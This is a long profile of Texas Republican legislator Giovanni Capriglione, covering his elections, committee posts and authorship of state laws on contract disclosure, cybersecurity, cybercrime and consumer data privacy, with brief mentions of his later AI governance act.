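# Giovanni Capriglione and his path to writing Texas AI law

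## Business career, elections and posts in the Texas House

Giovanni Capriglione is a Republican politician and investor from Southlake, Texas, a suburb between Dallas and Fort Worth. He has represented District 98 in the Texas House of Representatives since January 2013. He wrote a 2017 state cybersecurity act, a 2023 consumer privacy act, and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which became law in 2025.

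Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote TRAIGA, was a part-time lawmaker with his own investment business. A state legislator can matter to AI policy because much of American AI law is state law, and Congress had passed no general AI statute when Texas adopted TRAIGA. Texas has more than 30 million residents, and a company that serves them generally has to follow Texas law wherever its offices are.

### Physics, semiconductors and private equity

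Capriglione studied physics at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts and earned an MBA in finance at Santa Clara University in California, according to Texas Policy Research's *State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione*, a profile that draws on the official House website. Early in his career he worked for computer engineering companies that focused mainly on semiconductor design and internet products. He then joined a venture capital and private equity firm in the Dallas–Fort Worth area. His campaign's *About Giovanni* also says he was senior vice president of an investment firm, possibly the same one, where he managed portfolios of loans to American businesses and equity stakes in them. He now owns Texas Adventure Capital LLC, which serves fund managers and business owners and invests in small Texas companies.

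His semiconductor work is useful background for someone who would later write technology law, but neither biography names the companies, gives dates or explains what he did there. His finance career is better documented, and a Speaker of the House cited it when promoting him.

### How the Texas House works

The House has 150 members, who all face election every two years. The Legislature meets in regular session for 140 days in each odd-numbered year. During the interim, the period between sessions, committees can hold hearings and write reports, but the Legislature can't pass laws unless the governor calls a special session. Every bill has an author, the legislator who files it in the chamber where it starts. If it passes there, a member of the other chamber, called the sponsor, takes charge of it in that chamber. A representative like Capriglione can author House bills and sponsor Senate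 ones.

A bill goes first to a committee, whose chair decides whether to give it a hearing. If the committee approves the bill, the Calendars Committee usually has to schedule it for debate on the House floor. The Speaker, whom the members elect at the start of each regular session, appoints the chairs. Party is not the only consideration. In 2021 Speaker Dade Phelan, a Republican, chose Democrats to chair 13 of the 34 standing committees, according to The Texas Tribune. Loyalty to the Speaker also seems to matter a good deal. The Texas Tribune's *Texas House committee assignments extend power of experienced GOP leaders* (2025) reports that when Dustin Burrows became Speaker in 2025, he rewarded many of the allies who had stuck with him after the House Republican Caucus endorsed someone else.

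A House member who wants to pass bills has good reason to get along with the Speaker. Capriglione did, and as a result he lost the support of the activists who had helped elect him.

### Winning the seat and losing the Tea Party

District 98 covers Grapevine, Colleyville, Westlake and Keller, and parts of Southlake and Trophy Club, according to the local news outlet Community Impact (2024). No Democrat has come within 30 percentage points of Capriglione there, so the Republican primaries have effectively decided who holds the seat.

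Capriglione lost his first race for the Texas House in March 2010, when the incumbent, Vicki Truitt, beat him and two other challengers. He ran against her again in 2012 with the support of Tea Party groups, part of the anti-tax conservative movement that had spread through the Republican Party since 2009.

The Texas Tribune's *In Wealthy D-FW District, Truitt Fights Old Rival* describes a rough campaign in which Capriglione attacked Truitt for backing a failed 2009 plan to let some urban counties ask voters for higher local taxes or fees to fund transport projects. Truitt had said at the time that letting voters decide was important enough to "fall on the sword" for. Capriglione also promised that his first bill would make lawmakers disclose more of their income from public bodies. The promise was aimed at Truitt, whose health consultancy had contracts with the Tarrant County Hospital District.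 Her spokesman answered that the work was legal and ethical and had begun well before she became a legislator.

Truitt's campaign ran a website with an animated Capriglione digging up a coffin. Capriglione had been a vice president at a private equity firm that owned an Illinois cemetery, where staff had allegedly dug up graves to resell the plots. He said he had never worked on that account.

He won the primary of 29 May 2012 by 7,991 votes to 6,392, according to Ballotpedia's *Giovanni Capriglione*. Because he faced only a Libertarian in November, fewer than 15,000 primary voters had in effect chosen the district's representative. On primary night, Community Impact listed his platform as no new taxes, a better business climate, more open government, better Texas schools, opposition to abortion and a tighter border with Mexico, with no mention of technology.

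The Northeast Tarrant Tea Party, led by Julie McCarty, was among Capriglione's most important backers, but the alliance lasted only one term. In December 2014, at a panel the group organised, Capriglione said he would vote to keep Joe Straus as Speaker. The right of the Republican Party had spent years trying to unseat Straus, who was also a Republican, and its candidate this time was Scott Turner, a former professional football player. Capriglione said he was backing Straus because Turner could not win.

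Two months later Capriglione had a seat on Appropriations, the committee that writes the state budget. The Texas Observer's *State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione's Support for Joe Straus Sparks Backlash* (2015) calls his change of heart shrewd. The timing suggests a reward, but the article gives no evidence of an explicit bargain and notes that the vote did not require him to give up his other conservative positions. McCarty saw only a betrayal. By May 2015 Capriglione had blocked her on Facebook, and she was telling her followers that the group would have to replace him.

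Capriglione had no opponent in the 2016 primary. In 2018 Armin Mizani, a Keller city councilman, ran against him, saying he had Capriglione's old platform except that "I mean it". Texas Scorecard, a conservative outlet that openly sided with Mizani, reported that he accused Capriglione of voting to let school districts raise taxes without voter approval and of doing nothing to abolish "Robin Hood", the system that takes property tax money from richer school districts to benefit poorer ones. The outlet added that Capriglione's rating on a Fiscal Responsibility Index had dropped from an A to a C and then to 63 points, below the 68 that Truitt had when he ran against her.

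The article includes no reply from Capriglione. The closest thing to a reply on school finance is an earlier biography from his second term, The Bond Buyer's *Giovanni Capriglione*. It describes him serving on a school finance working group during the interim and pressing for equitable funding for Robin Hood districts, which casts some doubt on the claim that he had done nothing.

He beat Mizani by 11,763 votes to 6,995, or 62.7% to 37.3%, and later primary challengers did even worse. He could evidently hold the seat without the activists, whatever they had contributed in 2012. Ballotpedia gives the following results for all his races.

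| Year | Republican primary | General election |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lost to Vicki Truitt | Not on the ballot |
| 2012 | Beat Truitt, 7,991 to 6,392 (55.6%) | Beat Michael Goolsby (Libertarian) |
| 2014 | Unopposed | Unopposed |
| 2016 | Unopposed | Beat Maricela Sanchez Chibli (Democrat), 65,348 to 21,547 (75.2%) |
| 2018 | Beat Armin Mizani, 11,763 to 6,995 (62.7%) | Beat Mica Ringo (Democrat), 56,793 to 24,417, and H. Todd Moore (Libertarian), 2,007 (68.2%) |
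| 2020 | Unopposed | Beat Debra Edmondson (Democrat), 71,459 to 33,867 (67.8%) |
| 2022 | Beat Mitchell Ryan, 14,483 to 6,790 (68.1%) | Beat Shannon Elkins (Democrat), 52,385 to 26,665 (66.3%) |
| 2024 | Beat Brad Schofield, 15,860 to 6,936 (69.6%) | Beat Scott Bryan White (Democrat), 64,833 to 33,845 (65.7%) |

### Committee and leadership posts

Capriglione has served under four Speakers, three of whom made him chair of a full committee. In the list below, the entries for 2013 to 2017 come from Ballotpedia, except the 2015 subcommittee post, which comes from The Bond Buyer. The 2019 entries come from LegiPlex's *Giovanni Capriglione 2019*, a page in a legislative database, and the 2023 entries from the Texas House of Representatives' *Standing Committee Appointments by Member*. The 2025 entries come from his campaign.

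| Session | Speaker | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Joe Straus | Government Efficiency and Reform; International Trade and Intergovernmental Affairs |
| 2015 | Joe Straus | Appropriations; Investments and Financial Services (chair of its subcommittee on bond indebtedness); Local and Consent Calendars |
| 2017 | Joe Straus | Appropriations; General Investigating and Ethics; Government Transparency and Operation (vice chair); Local and Consent Calendars |
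| 2019 | Dennis Bonnen | Appropriations (chair of its subcommittee on infrastructure, resiliency and investment; chair of the full committee from January 2020); Pensions, Investments and Financial Services; a select committee on preventing mass violence |
| 2021 | Dade Phelan | Lost the Appropriations chair; Ballotpedia's list of his committees is blank |
| 2023 | Dade Phelan | Pensions, Investments and Financial Services (chair); Elections; Select Committee on Youth Health and Safety |
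| 2025 | Dustin Burrows | Delivery of Government Efficiency (chair); Ways and Means; a subcommittee on property tax appraisals |

Speaker Dennis Bonnen appointed Capriglione chair of the House Appropriations Committee on 17 January 2020 (Chevalier, *Breaking news*, 2020), after John Zerwas retired from the Legislature. Bonnen had kept Zerwas as chair when the 2019 session opened (The Texas Tribune, *Texas House Speaker Dennis Bonnen names committee chairs*, 2019), so LegiPlex's listing of Capriglione as chair for the 2019 Legislature is correct only for that Legislature's last year. Bonnen's statement, quoted in Tinsley's *Tarrant lawmaker appointed to guide the powerful Texas House Appropriations Committee*, praised Capriglione's long service on the committee, his experience as a small business owner and his "expertise on complex budgetary matters".

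This was arguably the most powerful job he ever held. The Legislature was not due back until January 2021, so he led the committee's interim work but never took a state budget through the House as its chair. In February 2021 Phelan, the new Speaker, gave the post to Greg Bonnen, Dennis Bonnen's brother. This was not necessarily a snub, since Chevalier had noted when Capriglione was appointed that he would serve only until a new Speaker made new assignments.

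Capriglione's lesser posts gave him more limited influence. He led the bond subcommittee's work on public debt and the infrastructure subcommittee's work on part of the budget. He was vice chair of Government Transparency and Operation in the session when his cybersecurity act passed, though a vice chair has little formal power beyond standing in for the chair. In 2023 Phelan made him chair of Pensions, Investments and Financial Services, which let him decide which bills on pension funds and finance got a hearing. His privacy act, from the same session, had little to do with pensions. In the interim after that session, he chaired a select committee on artificial intelligence.

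Until then, his formal authority had mostly been over money, and his technology laws did not come from the committees he ran. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Tarrant County Republican won't seek reelection to TX House* notes that he chairs the Innovation and Technology Caucus, which was a more likely base for them. A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators with a shared interest. It cannot hold up a bill or vote one out to the floor, but it can build support among members and develop proposals. Capriglione later credited the caucus's executive director, Spencer Ward, with a crucial role in advancing technology policy.

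In 2025 the House created its Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, or DOGE committee, and Burrows made Capriglione its first chair. The committee is separate from the federal body with the same initials. Capriglione could now author a technology bill and also run the committee that heard it, so he did not have to persuade another chair to schedule a hearing. He filled both roles for House Bill 150, which set up the Texas Cyber Command, according to The Texas Tribune's *Rep. Giovanni Capriglione, first Texas DOGE chair, will not seek reelection*. By his campaign's account, he tied for the most enacted bills of any House member that session.

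### The wider record

Most of what Capriglione campaigned on, and much of what he is proudest of, has nothing to do with technology. Ballotpedia lists five themes from his 2014 campaign website: the economy, taxes, abortion, education and open government. He pushed for a state gold depository from his first term, and in 2015 he authored House Bill 483, which created the Texas Bullion Depository, the first state-administered store of precious metals in the United States. He also says he led the fight for the Human Life Protection Act, the 2021 law that banned nearly all abortions in Texas once the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. In 2013 he said that Wendy Davis, a Democratic senator, should personally repay the state for the special sessions that followed her filibuster of an abortion bill. Davis and her allies replied that a Republican governor had called those sessions and Republican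 leaders had set their agendas. Capriglione also claims credit for investing the Rainy Day Fund, the state's savings reserve, in ways that earned hundreds of millions of dollars more. His own 2025 summary of his career listed the depository, abortion, the fund and government transparency before cybersecurity, AI, data privacy and a state Bitcoin reserve.

### Leaving the House

That summary came in a statement of 22 July 2025, in which Capriglione announced that he would not run again, after saying in June that he would. In the statement, published in full on his campaign's website, he wrote that he had accomplished what he set out to do and that it was "time for a new chapter". He looked forward to more time with his family and promised to use the rest of his term to see that the laws of the 2025 session "are implemented faithfully and effectively". He named no next job and wrote that he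 did not yet know what the future held.

Mizani, by then the mayor of Keller, entered the race the next day, giving up a bid for the state Senate. On the night of the 3 March 2026 primaries, KERA News' *Armin Mizani, Cate Brennan lead race for Texas House District 98 primary* (2026) reported that he and the Democrat Cate Brennan were leading their races. Branch Politics' *Texas State Representative, District 98, Republican Primary* lists Mizani with 13,886 votes, or 53.2%, enough to avoid a runoff, followed by Fred Tate with 43.3% and Zdenka Wilcox with 3.5%. Brennan, who has worked as a nonprofit executive director according to Ballotpedia's *Cate Brennan*, was Mizani's opponent in the general election of 3 November 2026.

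The winner of that race takes the seat when Capriglione's term ends on 12 January 2027. Democrats won control of the House for the first time in more than two decades, and voters removed Governor Greg Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick the same night, according to *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026). Republicans kept the Senate, according to *Texas election results* (Evans, 2026). The next Speaker will appoint new committee chairs, including one for the DOGE committee if the House keeps it.

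## Contract disclosure and cybersecurity laws, 2013 to 2025

Capriglione's first bill kept the disclosure promise he had made in 2012. "Citizens don't trust politicians", he said in *Representative Capriglione Champions Transparency With First Legislation* (2013), a statement on his campaign's website. Texas legislators had to name their businesses on the financial statements they filed with the Texas Ethics Commission, but not those businesses' clients. Truitt had therefore listed her consultancy without mentioning its work for the hospital district, as The Texas Tribune's *Ethics Bill Would Shed Light on Contracts* (2015) explains. House Bill 524, which Capriglione filed in January 2013, would have made state elected officials report their contracts with government bodies, along with those of their close relatives and of any business in which the family owned at least half. It would not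 have banned any of these contracts.

### The hearing of February 2013

The House State Affairs Committee heard the bill on 27 February 2013, and its senior Republicans were openly hostile. Harvey Hilderbran called it a "vendetta" against Truitt, according to The Texas Tribune's *Lawmakers Slam Disclosure Bill* (2013). He used an iPad to pull up the attack website Capriglione had run against her and asked Capriglione whether he was proud of it. Capriglione seemed unprepared and said he would try to take the site down. He denied bad motives and said the bill was a campaign promise. When Patricia Harless asked whether he thought House members were unethical, he answered, "No, but we have to set the bar higher and higher", according to The Texas Tribune's *Freshman Lawmaker Gets a Lesson in Pack Behavior* (2013).

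Members also objected to the bill itself. Harless thought relatives should not have to disclose anything, and Dan Huberty worried that the reports would reveal a company's business model to competitors. Capriglione offered to exclude siblings and exempt amounts below $10,000.

The bill plainly grew out of the campaign, so Capriglione's colleagues had some reason to suspect a grudge. But Truitt had already lost her seat, and a grudge alone doesn't explain very well why he kept pressing for the same disclosure until it passed four years later.

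After press coverage and automated calls to voters from the conservative group Empower Texans, the committee approved a compromise version in early May. The compromise then missed the deadline for a House vote, according to The Texas Tribune's *House Disclosure Bill Won't Get a Vote* (2013). The House added the measure to a bill renewing the Texas Ethics Commission, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it in private (The Texas Tribune's *Lawmaker Transparency Bills Got Little Traction*, 2013). Governor Rick Perry vetoed what was left of that bill.

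That spring, Capriglione voted against a disclosure bill, Senate Bill 346, which would have made some politically active nonprofits name their donors. He told The Texas Tribune for *Irony Abounds in Debate Over Ethics Proposals* (2013) that he objected to an exemption for labor unions and would otherwise have voted yes, "though still with concerns". His reason is believable because even the bill's supporters thought the exemption was a problem, but the vote was also convenient, since one likely target of the bill was Texans for Fiscal Responsibility, a key backer of his campaign.

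### House Bill 1295 and the contractors

In February 2015 Capriglione refiled the 2013 bill, along with a second bill to get the same information from the contracts themselves. He told The Texas Tribune that the second bill might be "a little more palatable to legislators". That bill, House Bill 1295, passed the House 135 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 1, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June.

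The final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1295* (2015), applies to cities, counties, public school districts, special-purpose districts and state agencies, including public universities. It covers contracts worth at least $1 million and contracts of any size that the governing body must vote on before anyone signs. It exempts sponsored university research, some health contracts and contracts between state agencies.

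Before the government body can enter into the contract, the company has to submit a list of its "interested parties" under penalty of perjury. These are the people with a controlling interest in the company, plus the brokers, advisers and lawyers who help arrange the deal. The House Research Organization's *Requiring disclosure of parties in contracts with governmental entities* (2015) describes an earlier version that would have covered anyone who benefited financially. The Texas Ethics Commission later defined a controlling interest as more than 10% of the company, a seat on a board of ten or fewer, or a job as one of its top officers. The company fills in Form 1295 on the commission's website. Once the government body confirms it has received the form, the commission posts it online.

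No witness opposed the bill in the House committee, and the state's budget board expected no significant cost to local governments (Parks, *Fiscal Note, 84th Legislative Regular Session*, 2015). Local officials and purchasing staff still had concerns, according to County Progress' *Government Code 2252, 84th and 85th Legislative Sessions*. The law turned out to cover most county contracts because most need a vote of the commissioners court, the county's governing body.

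Christy Drake-Adams, a lawyer for the Texas Municipal League, described the cities' difficulties in *Legal Q&A* (2016). It was unclear which transactions required the form. A company with no interested parties still had to file one, and some companies had to report the same interest again on an older conflict-of-interest form. It was also unclear what would happen to a city that broke the law, because the commission could write rules but not enforce the act.

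Most of this was a paperwork problem, but weak enforcement was a more serious flaw. Capriglione tried to fix it in 2017 with a follow-up bill, also called *H.B. No. 1295*, which included more exemptions and a fine for companies that failed to file. The fine was $500 for the first day and $100 for each day after that, up to $10,000. Legislators instead used another bill, Senate Bill 255, to exempt publicly traded companies and utilities and remove the notary requirement. The Texas Ethics Commission's *Form 1295 Certificate of Interested Parties* still states that the commission has no authority to enforce the law.

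### Lawmakers' own contracts

The 2013 proposal became law in 2017 as House Bill 501. Officials now have to report government contracts worth $2,500 or more each if the year's total exceeds $10,000. The rule covers contracts held by the official, a spouse, a dependent child, or a business in which they own at least 50%. Capriglione called the bill "a humongous leap forward" in The Texas Tribune's *Legislature approves bill requiring disclosure of government contracts* (2017). But legislators had removed a requirement to report referral fees. They also let officials correct an honest mistake without penalty within 14 days of noticing it.

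The act did not take effect until January 2019. Supporters argued that an earlier date might lead some legislators to retire before their terms ended, leaving taxpayers to pay for special elections, according to the House Research Organization's *Expanding disclosure requirements in state ethics reporting* (2017).

The 50% threshold was the main point of dispute. Briscoe Cain, a Republican from Deer Park, wanted to lower it to the 10% that applied to contractors, then offered 20% as a compromise. Texas Scorecard, an outlet hostile to Capriglione, reported that he led the opposition to Cain's amendment and argued that the lower threshold would create too much work for legislators. The outlet's criticism had some merit, because Capriglione's follow-up bill in the same session would have lowered the threshold for contractors to 5%.

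The gap is smaller in practice than Texas Scorecard suggested. Officials already had to list every firm in which they owned at least 5%, so a reporter can look up a legislator's 15% stake and then search for that firm's Form 1295. A reporter can't use this method for exempt companies, or for contracts under $1 million that need no vote.

Capriglione tried again in 2023 with House Bill 2492, which dealt with the release of contract information under the state's public information law. The bill never got a hearing in the State Affairs Committee, which had rebuked him ten years earlier (Texas Press Association, *HB 2492*, 2023).

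### The Texas Cybersecurity Act

Capriglione's first major technology laws came in 2017, with House Bill 8, the Texas Cybersecurity Act, and House Bill 9, the Texas Cybercrime Act. Some state systems dated from the 1980s, and he wanted better protection for the personal data on them. In Benton's *Cyberdefense for Texas State Government* (2019), an article published by the state comptroller, he said both bills came out of talks with technology experts in his district and others in Austin. He said more than 50 people and organizations gave input, including companies, trade groups, cities, universities and police. The witness list for House Bill 8 is consistent with his account. Trade groups such as CompTIA and TechNet supported the bill, and nobody testified against it.

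The Texas Cybersecurity Act (2017) assigns most of its duties to state agencies and the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency.

Every state agency must assess the security of its systems, networks and stored data at least once every two years and report the results to DIR, the governor, the lieutenant governor and the Speaker. The committee's version would have required an independent assessment every five years, but critics objected to the cost, according to the House Research Organization's *Creating cybersecurity-related requirements for state agencies* (2017). The final act required more frequent assessments but no outside assessor.

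Websites and apps that handle confidential data also need a penetration test, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Universities must run the test before they launch the site or app. Other agencies must fix any weakness the test finds and send DIR a data security plan every two years.

An agency that discovers or suspects a breach has 48 hours to tell DIR, or the secretary of state if the breach involves election data. The agency has a separate duty to notify the people whose data the breach exposed.

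The act required DIR to set up an information-sharing center where agencies could exchange warnings and advice, and to support it without using money from DIR's regular state appropriation.

Each agency's security plan must include a written acknowledgment that the agency's head, chief financial officer and other designated executives know about the risks. The committee's stricter version would have required the head to approve the plan every year and take full responsibility for security.

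The act also created select committees on cybersecurity in the House and Senate to study the agencies' plans and weaknesses. Both reported to the Legislature for the 2019 session. Capriglione chaired a committee of the Texas Cybersecurity Council, a group of public and private leaders. His committee was preparing recommendations for new laws.

Some critics thought the bill was a good idea but would achieve nothing without money. Capriglione's office counted $30.6 million for security upgrades in the 2018–19 state budget. About 95% of it went to the Texas Education Agency and the departments of transportation, juvenile justice and public safety. The total somewhat overstates security spending, because it includes $6.8 million for an "infrastructure refresh" at the juvenile justice department and nearly $6 million for a student data system that was only partly about security.

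The act also closed some government records and meetings to the public. Any governmental body can now hold a closed meeting about security assessments, network security or the placing of security staff and devices. Previously, only DIR's board could do so. Agencies must remove confidential security details from the contracts they post online.

This confidentiality is in tension with Capriglione's work on contract disclosure, though the two aims are compatible. The public can know who profits from a firewall contract without knowing how the firewall works. Agencies must also give the public a summary of their vulnerability reports on request, without the sensitive details. However, the confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an agency has fixed its problems.

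### The Texas Cybercrime Act

House Bill 9 added three offenses to the state's criminal law:

- Electronic access interference means deliberately cutting off access to a computer system or network without the owner's consent. It is a third-degree felony.
- Electronic data tampering covers deliberately altering data or introducing malicious code, such as ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays.
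- Unlawful decryption means deliberately decrypting someone's encrypted private information.

Penalties for the last two range from a Class C misdemeanor, which carries only a fine, to a first-degree felony. They depend on the money involved and on whether a client or patient of the victim was hurt or killed. The act does not target companies that test their own defenses.

Capriglione gave a local example of the danger from October 2016, when an 18-year-old student posted a link on Twitter that made people's phones call Tarrant County's 911 service. The service estimated that it had received at least 850 hang-up calls, which slowed its response to real emergencies.

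### Training, the Cyber Command and the results

The 2017 act required DIR to set training guidelines for agencies' technology staff. In 2019, House Bill 3834, which Capriglione also wrote, added yearly cybersecurity training for ordinary state and local government employees who use computers at work.

Capriglione's last major security law was House Bill 150 of 2025, which created the Texas Cyber Command, an agency that helps defend public bodies and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Governor Abbott had made the command one of his emergency priorities for the session.

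By September 2026 the Texas Cyber Command was headquartered at UT San Antonio, with Timothy "TJ" White as its chief. The White House had chosen Texas as the first state for a pilot program to protect water systems, according to the command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026).

It is much easier to show that agencies carried out these laws than that the laws made Texas safer. By early 2019, DIR had published training guidelines, begun monthly exercises for security staff and sent the Legislature a report on the first round of agency assessments. Benton reports that DIR had also signed a contract with AT&T that let agencies and local governments buy security monitoring.

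Capriglione said DIR's security center had blocked 2.46 billion communication attempts from "known bad actors" in a few months, but that figure mostly shows how much hostile traffic there was. The secretary of state's office found the voter registration database "as secure as currently possible" in an election security study ordered by House Bill 8, but it was judging a system in its own area of responsibility. A count of successful breaches before and after 2017 would be better evidence if it allowed for the new reporting rules, which would probably raise the number of known breaches even if security improved.

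On 2 December 2026, the website and phone lines of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality stopped working. The agency confirmed a cyberattack the next day and said the command was helping it respond, according to Greig's *Texas investigating cyberattack on state environmental agency* (2026). Employees said they had been told to stay off the office network. The command would not say whether the attack involved ransomware.

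## Consumer privacy laws, 2019 to 2023

Capriglione's cybersecurity acts mostly concerned data that the state held. In 2019 he turned to the personal data that companies collect and met far more resistance. His first consumer privacy bill shrank to a deadline for reporting breaches and a study group. Two sessions later, he passed a general privacy law that most business groups could accept.

### House Bill 4390

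The filed version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 4390* (2019) covered companies that did business in Texas, had more than 50 employees and collected identifying information from more than 5,000 people, households or devices. A company also needed to have more than $25 million in yearly revenue or earn at least half its revenue from processing such information.

Its main rule was that a company could not process people's information unless they explicitly agreed or a law required it. The company could collect only what it needed for a purpose it had disclosed. When a customer closed an account, the company had to stop using the customer's information that day and delete it within 30 days. The company also had to let people see their information, run a data security program and get yearly confirmation that its data contractors were complying.

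Six years before TRAIGA, Capriglione's bill proposed conditions on private companies' use of AI. Before a company used "algorithmic, machine learning, or artificial intelligence processing" on personal information, it had to carry out a documented assessment and find the processing "reasonably free from bias and error" and unlikely to cause a substantial privacy risk. The bill listed price discrimination, embarrassment and unfavorable hiring decisions among these risks.

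CompTIA, the Texas Association of Business and the Texas Technology Consortium testified against the bill, according to the House Research Organization's *Creating the Texas Privacy Protection Advisory Council* (2019). Another 21 organizations registered opposition, including AT&T, TechNet, the data company RELX and groups representing insurers, landlords, retailers and manufacturers. CompTIA and TechNet had supported Capriglione's cybersecurity act two years earlier. The Texas Bankers Association testified for the bill, which was probably easier for banks to support because it exempted data they handled under federal financial privacy law.

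Trey Martinez Fischer, a Democrat, had filed a rival bill that essentially copied California's privacy act, as Manatt's *Changes to Data Breach Notification Deep in the Heart of Texas* (2019) explains. His bill never left the House Business and Industry Committee, which approved a much-reduced version of Capriglione's bill 7 to 0. Martinez Fischer voted for Capriglione's bill.

The act that the Texas Legislature passed in May 2019 required companies to notify people affected by a breach within 60 days of confirming it. The old law had required notice "as quickly as possible". If a breach affected at least 250 Texans, the company also had to report it to the attorney general within 60 days. The rest of the act created the Texas Privacy Protection Advisory Council, with 15 members: six legislators, seven people from industry and two from privacy nonprofits or universities. The act contained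 none of the rules on consent, deletion or AI.

### The advisory council and the 2021 bills

Capriglione co-chaired the council with Senator Jane Nelson, as the Texas Senate's *Texas Privacy Protection Advisory Council* records. The act required it to recommend "specific statutory changes" by 1 September 2020. Three days late, it issued a 12-page report with six broad recommendations:

- State agencies should follow privacy standards and keep their policies up to date.
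- New laws should balance consumer protection and data security within a fair system of regulation.
- They should take account of federal rules on health and banking data.
- They should leave room for new technology and business standards.
- They should not conflict with existing laws in Texas and other states.
- The Legislature should consider strengthening Texans' right to know how their information is used.

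Byte Back's *Texas Privacy Protection Advisory Council Issues Interim Report* (2020) points out that the council's report took no position on whether Texans should be able to see, correct or delete their data, or on who should enforce a privacy law. Steve Perkins, a market research consultant who had followed the council closely, called the recommendations "vacuous". He told Duball, in *Privacy pros underwhelmed by Texas privacy council's report*, that the council had held no official meetings before August 2020. That month it sent out a three-question survey, 18 days before its deadline.

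CDIA, a trade group for the consumer data industry, blamed COVID-19 and personnel changes in the House for the limited work. Capriglione himself had taken over the Appropriations Committee that January. The pandemic prevented a hearing planned for March, but Perkins noted that other parts of the state government were meeting on Zoom. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, suggested that legislators might have been negotiating over the 2019 bills in private. Neither co-chair answered Duball's questions.

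In 2021 Capriglione filed at least three privacy bills. House Bill 3741, his second attempt at a general privacy law, went to the Business and Industry Committee on 22 March and got no further, according to LegiScan's *TX HB3741* (2021). The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 4164*, which also failed, would have let people move their information from one business to another, including as part of a sale.

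His one success was House Bill 3746, which requires the attorney general to publish more information about data breaches. Nobody opposed it in committee, and the Texas Association of Business registered its support, according to the House Research Organization's *Requiring certain notification of breaches of secure computerized data* (2021). In *Texas at the Crossroads*, the advocacy group Texas Appleseed welcomed the law and two other new laws on data, but said Texans still lacked control over the data businesses held.

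### The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act

Capriglione's third general privacy bill began as House Bill 1844 and became House Bill 4, a number that marked it as a priority. His joint authors were the Republicans Dustin Burrows and Morgan Meyer and the Democrat Oscar Longoria, according to the Austin television station KVUE. Longoria chaired the committee that heard the bill, and Burrows became Speaker two years later. No member of either chamber voted against it.

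As enacted, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 4* (2023) applies to companies that process or sell personal data and either do business in Texas or make products or services that Texans use. "Processing" includes collecting and storing data, so the act covers almost any sizable company. It exempts government bodies, nonprofits, universities, electric utilities, many health care organizations, and financial institutions subject to federal privacy rules. It protects people as private individuals, not as employees or job applicants.

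Small businesses, as the US Small Business Administration defines them, have only one main duty, which is to get a person's consent before selling sensitive data. Larger companies need consent to process sensitive data at all. Sensitive data includes health diagnoses, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, immigration status, fingerprints used for identification, data from children under 13, and a person's location to within 1,750 feet.

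Consumers can ask a larger company to:

- confirm whether it has their data and show it to them
- correct mistakes
- delete the data
- give them a portable copy of data they provided
- stop selling their data or using it for targeted advertising
- stop using it for certain kinds of profiling.

The company has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45. If it refuses, the consumer can appeal to the company and then complain to the attorney general.

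Profiling means fully automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's finances, health, reliability or behavior. Consumers can opt out when a company uses it to help decide whether they get loans, housing, insurance, health care, education, jobs or basic necessities, or to help make criminal justice decisions. A large landlord that scores prospective tenants by computer would probably have to honor the opt-out. The act exempts banks, most hospitals, universities, state agencies and job applicants' data, so the right is narrower than this list suggests.

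Companies must also assess the risks and benefits in writing before some kinds of processing, including profiling that could foreseeably lead to unlawful discrimination. The attorney general can demand the assessment, but the public can't see it. The requirement is a weaker version of the 2019 proposal, which would have barred AI processing until the company had found it safe.

| | House Bill 4390 as filed (2019) | House Bill 4 as enacted (2023) |
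|---|---|---|
| Consent | For almost all processing | For sensitive data and undisclosed, incompatible purposes |
| Automated processing | Only after an assessment for bias, error and privacy risk | Opt-out for major decisions; assessment of risky profiling |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of a closed account | On request |
| Detailed rules | Written by the attorney general | None required |
| Cure period | None | 30 days |
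| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, $1 million in total | $7,500 per violation, no total limit |

Only the attorney general can enforce the 2023 act; individuals have no private right of action. The office must give a company 30 days' written notice of the alleged violation before suing. It can't sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and provides a written statement, with evidence, that it has done so. A company faces penalties only if it continues the violation after the 30 days or breaks its written statement. Capriglione later used a similar enforcement model in TRAIGA.

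### Virginia's model and the Texas changes

The act mainly follows Virginia's 2021 privacy law. Byte Back's *Texas Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2023) calls it a more consumer-friendly version and says the biggest difference is how it determines which companies are covered. States that followed Virginia usually covered companies that had data on a set number of residents, often 100,000, or that had less data but earned much of their revenue by selling it. Texas instead based coverage on the federal definition of a small business. It also required companies that sell sensitive or biometric data to post a notice, such as "We may sell your sensitive personal data."

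Texas joined California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana in requiring companies to honor universal opt-outs. A consumer can set a browser or device to signal to every website not to sell their data or use it for targeted advertising. But a company can ignore the signal if it can't process it or doesn't handle similar requests under other states' laws. Texas left out the extra protection that Connecticut and Montana gave children aged 13 to 15, and it did not follow Colorado in covering nonprofits.

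### Capriglione's reasons and his critics

"I've always felt consumers in Texas should have some rights," Capriglione told The Dallas Morning News, as Dallas Innovates reported. His office's summary, *HB4 HB 1844 Data Privacy Overview*, says Texas had to act because there were no federal rules. It also says the bill should be compatible with other states' laws to keep companies' costs down. In a March 2023 interview, he described the bill as business-friendly, according to Perkins Coie's *Saddle Up*. He wanted it to take effect early in 2024 because he expected most companies to be following similar laws elsewhere already. Negotiators later postponed the date from March to July 2024. At the end of the interview, he discussed AI and possible laws on automated decisions.

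Texas Appleseed testified for the bill, but in *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act, H.B 4* (2023), Consumer Reports opposed the version before the House committee. It argued that an opt-out system puts too much work on consumers. When it had hundreds of volunteers test California's system, burdensome or broken procedures stopped them from opting out about 14% of the time. Consumer Reports asked Texas to require universal opt-outs, and the final act did.

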